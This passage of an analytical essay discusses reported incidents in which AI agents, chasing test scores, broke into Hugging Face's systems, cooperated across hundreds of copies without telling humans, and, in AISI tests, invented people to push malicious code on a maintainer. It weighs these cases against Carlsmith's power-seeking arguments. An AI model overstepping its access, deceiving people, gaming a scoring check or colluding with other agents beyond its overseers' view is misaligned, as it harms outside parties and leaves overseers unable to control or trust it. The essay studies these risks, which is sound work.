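These numbers are rough, because nobody checked the classifications in detail. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for much of its analysis, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it.

The agents sought information about the scoring in order to pass. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without completing the tasks. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had got the answers, and they looked for a way to get past that check. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted their answers at once, and breaking into another company gained them nothing they needed.

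### Power sought for a test score

OpenAI didn't intend the break-in, and misunderstanding doesn't explain it well, because agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task. One gave its reasons for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents seem to have pursued a passing score by any means, whereas OpenAI wanted them to pass in the permitted way.

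There is some room for doubt, because a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate with one another in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR couldn't run the internal model and did not investigate how its training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running the models in similar situations and searching the training data. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the data to see what changed.

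The agents sought power in Carlsmith's sense. Login details and access to other computers help with many different goals, and two thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought them. So the case very probably counts as misaligned power-seeking, although the agents were only trying to pass a test. METR doesn't report that any agent aimed to rule humans, but the definition doesn't require that aim.

Resource acquisition describes part of this behaviour, but self-preservation describes it badly. Several agents volunteered for experiments that could crash them or make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One hesitated to give up its remaining computing budget but, after pressure from another agent, decided that the benefit to the group was worth more. Carlsmith's broader idea of power, which includes other agents with similar goals, covers this better than any of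 the five drives, so replacing the list of drives with power is an improvement in this case.

The cooperation also matters to the disempowerment premise. Carlsmith's hope that misaligned systems might obstruct one another, or that humans could use some AI systems to restrain others, depends on how the systems treat each other. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that did. None of these agents had been assigned to monitor the others, so monitors might behave differently. Still, hundreds of copies of similar models cooperated without anyone arranging it, and very few refused.

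The evidence is mixed on whether people could stop the agents. OpenAI had found a security problem in early July, paused some tests and moved to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day. But many agents stopped running on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th, after the agents had had access to its systems for days. OpenAI has said that agents compromised parts of its own infrastructure after that date, a period METR did not examine.

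### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a related problem later the same month in a test that set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The models had access to the real internet, and their developers' filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

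Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. The 21 per cent is an uncertain estimate, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents picked up accounts it had left behind.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The label suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted, which fits AISI's explanation that the agent was trying to complete its task. Both this label and "misaligned power-seeking" can apply to the same system, because "genie behavior" describes how the trouble starts and "misaligned power-seeking" describes what the system does next, such as taking over somebody else's computer to complete its task.

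This case is harder to classify than the one at Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet, and an error in some prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real.

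If it did understand, the case adds evidence of willingness to act against humans, which METR's evidence lacks. At Hugging Face, an agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and consulted the other agents first. One vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. In the British tests, an agent went much further than that email would have. This gives some support to the arguments that require such willingness, but it comes from very few runs. The outcome depended on a careful maintainer, and AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow.

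### What GPT-4o would not do

Sceptics can also cite the behaviour of AI systems. Thorstad tried Russell's example of the cancer cure on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best even then. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. Its reply was no, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives without causing unnecessary harm. Its replies also rejected collecting keys without opening chests, the mistake that a much simpler agent had made.

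The exchange is good evidence against one old fear, that a system will take a badly worded goal literally because it can't tell what people mean. It is much weaker evidence about what a system will do. GPT-4o answered a question about an imaginary situation, where it had no task to complete and giving the right answer had no downside. The agents at Hugging Face could also identify the right answer, since some of them considered whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did.

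The later behaviour of AI systems therefore weakens the inference from moral understanding to good conduct, but it doesn't refute Thorstad's conclusion that nobody has shown they will be misaligned enough to disempower humanity. Breaking into a company to pass a test is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and a few agents did hold back at particular points. METR did not investigate whether the same agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

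### How far the evidence reaches

These cases are mainly evidence about the early premises of the arguments for disempowerment. To complete ordinary tasks, AI systems sometimes resist limits or gain access that nobody gave them, so a system does not need grand ambitions to behave this way.

These incidents can make AI power-seeking more likely without making human disempowerment more likely. In the earlier example, AI systems sought power in 60 of 100 equally likely futures and disempowered humanity in six. Suppose the incidents persuade someone who held that view that AI systems will seek power in 90. If the only power-seeking in the extra 30 futures is break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, disempowerment still happens in six, and its rate among the power-seeking futures falls from 10 per cent to about 6.7. Applying the old rate to all 90 would wrongly give nine futures with disempowerment.

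She might have other reasons to raise her estimate. Cooperation among hundreds of agents could make later systems harder to stop, and the near miss in the British tests suggests that human checks may not work well against more capable systems. But the same incidents led to fixes. AISI is restricting internet access in its tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent as it acts, the kind of response Carlsmith hoped warning shots would produce.

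None of these systems had an opportunity to disempower humanity, so their behaviour can't show directly whether they would take one or succeed. Better evidence about the later premises would come from cases where systems held on to what they had gained after people found out and tried to take it back. At Hugging Face, the agents still running when the company cut them off mostly noticed that their access had stopped working, and some decided to wait.
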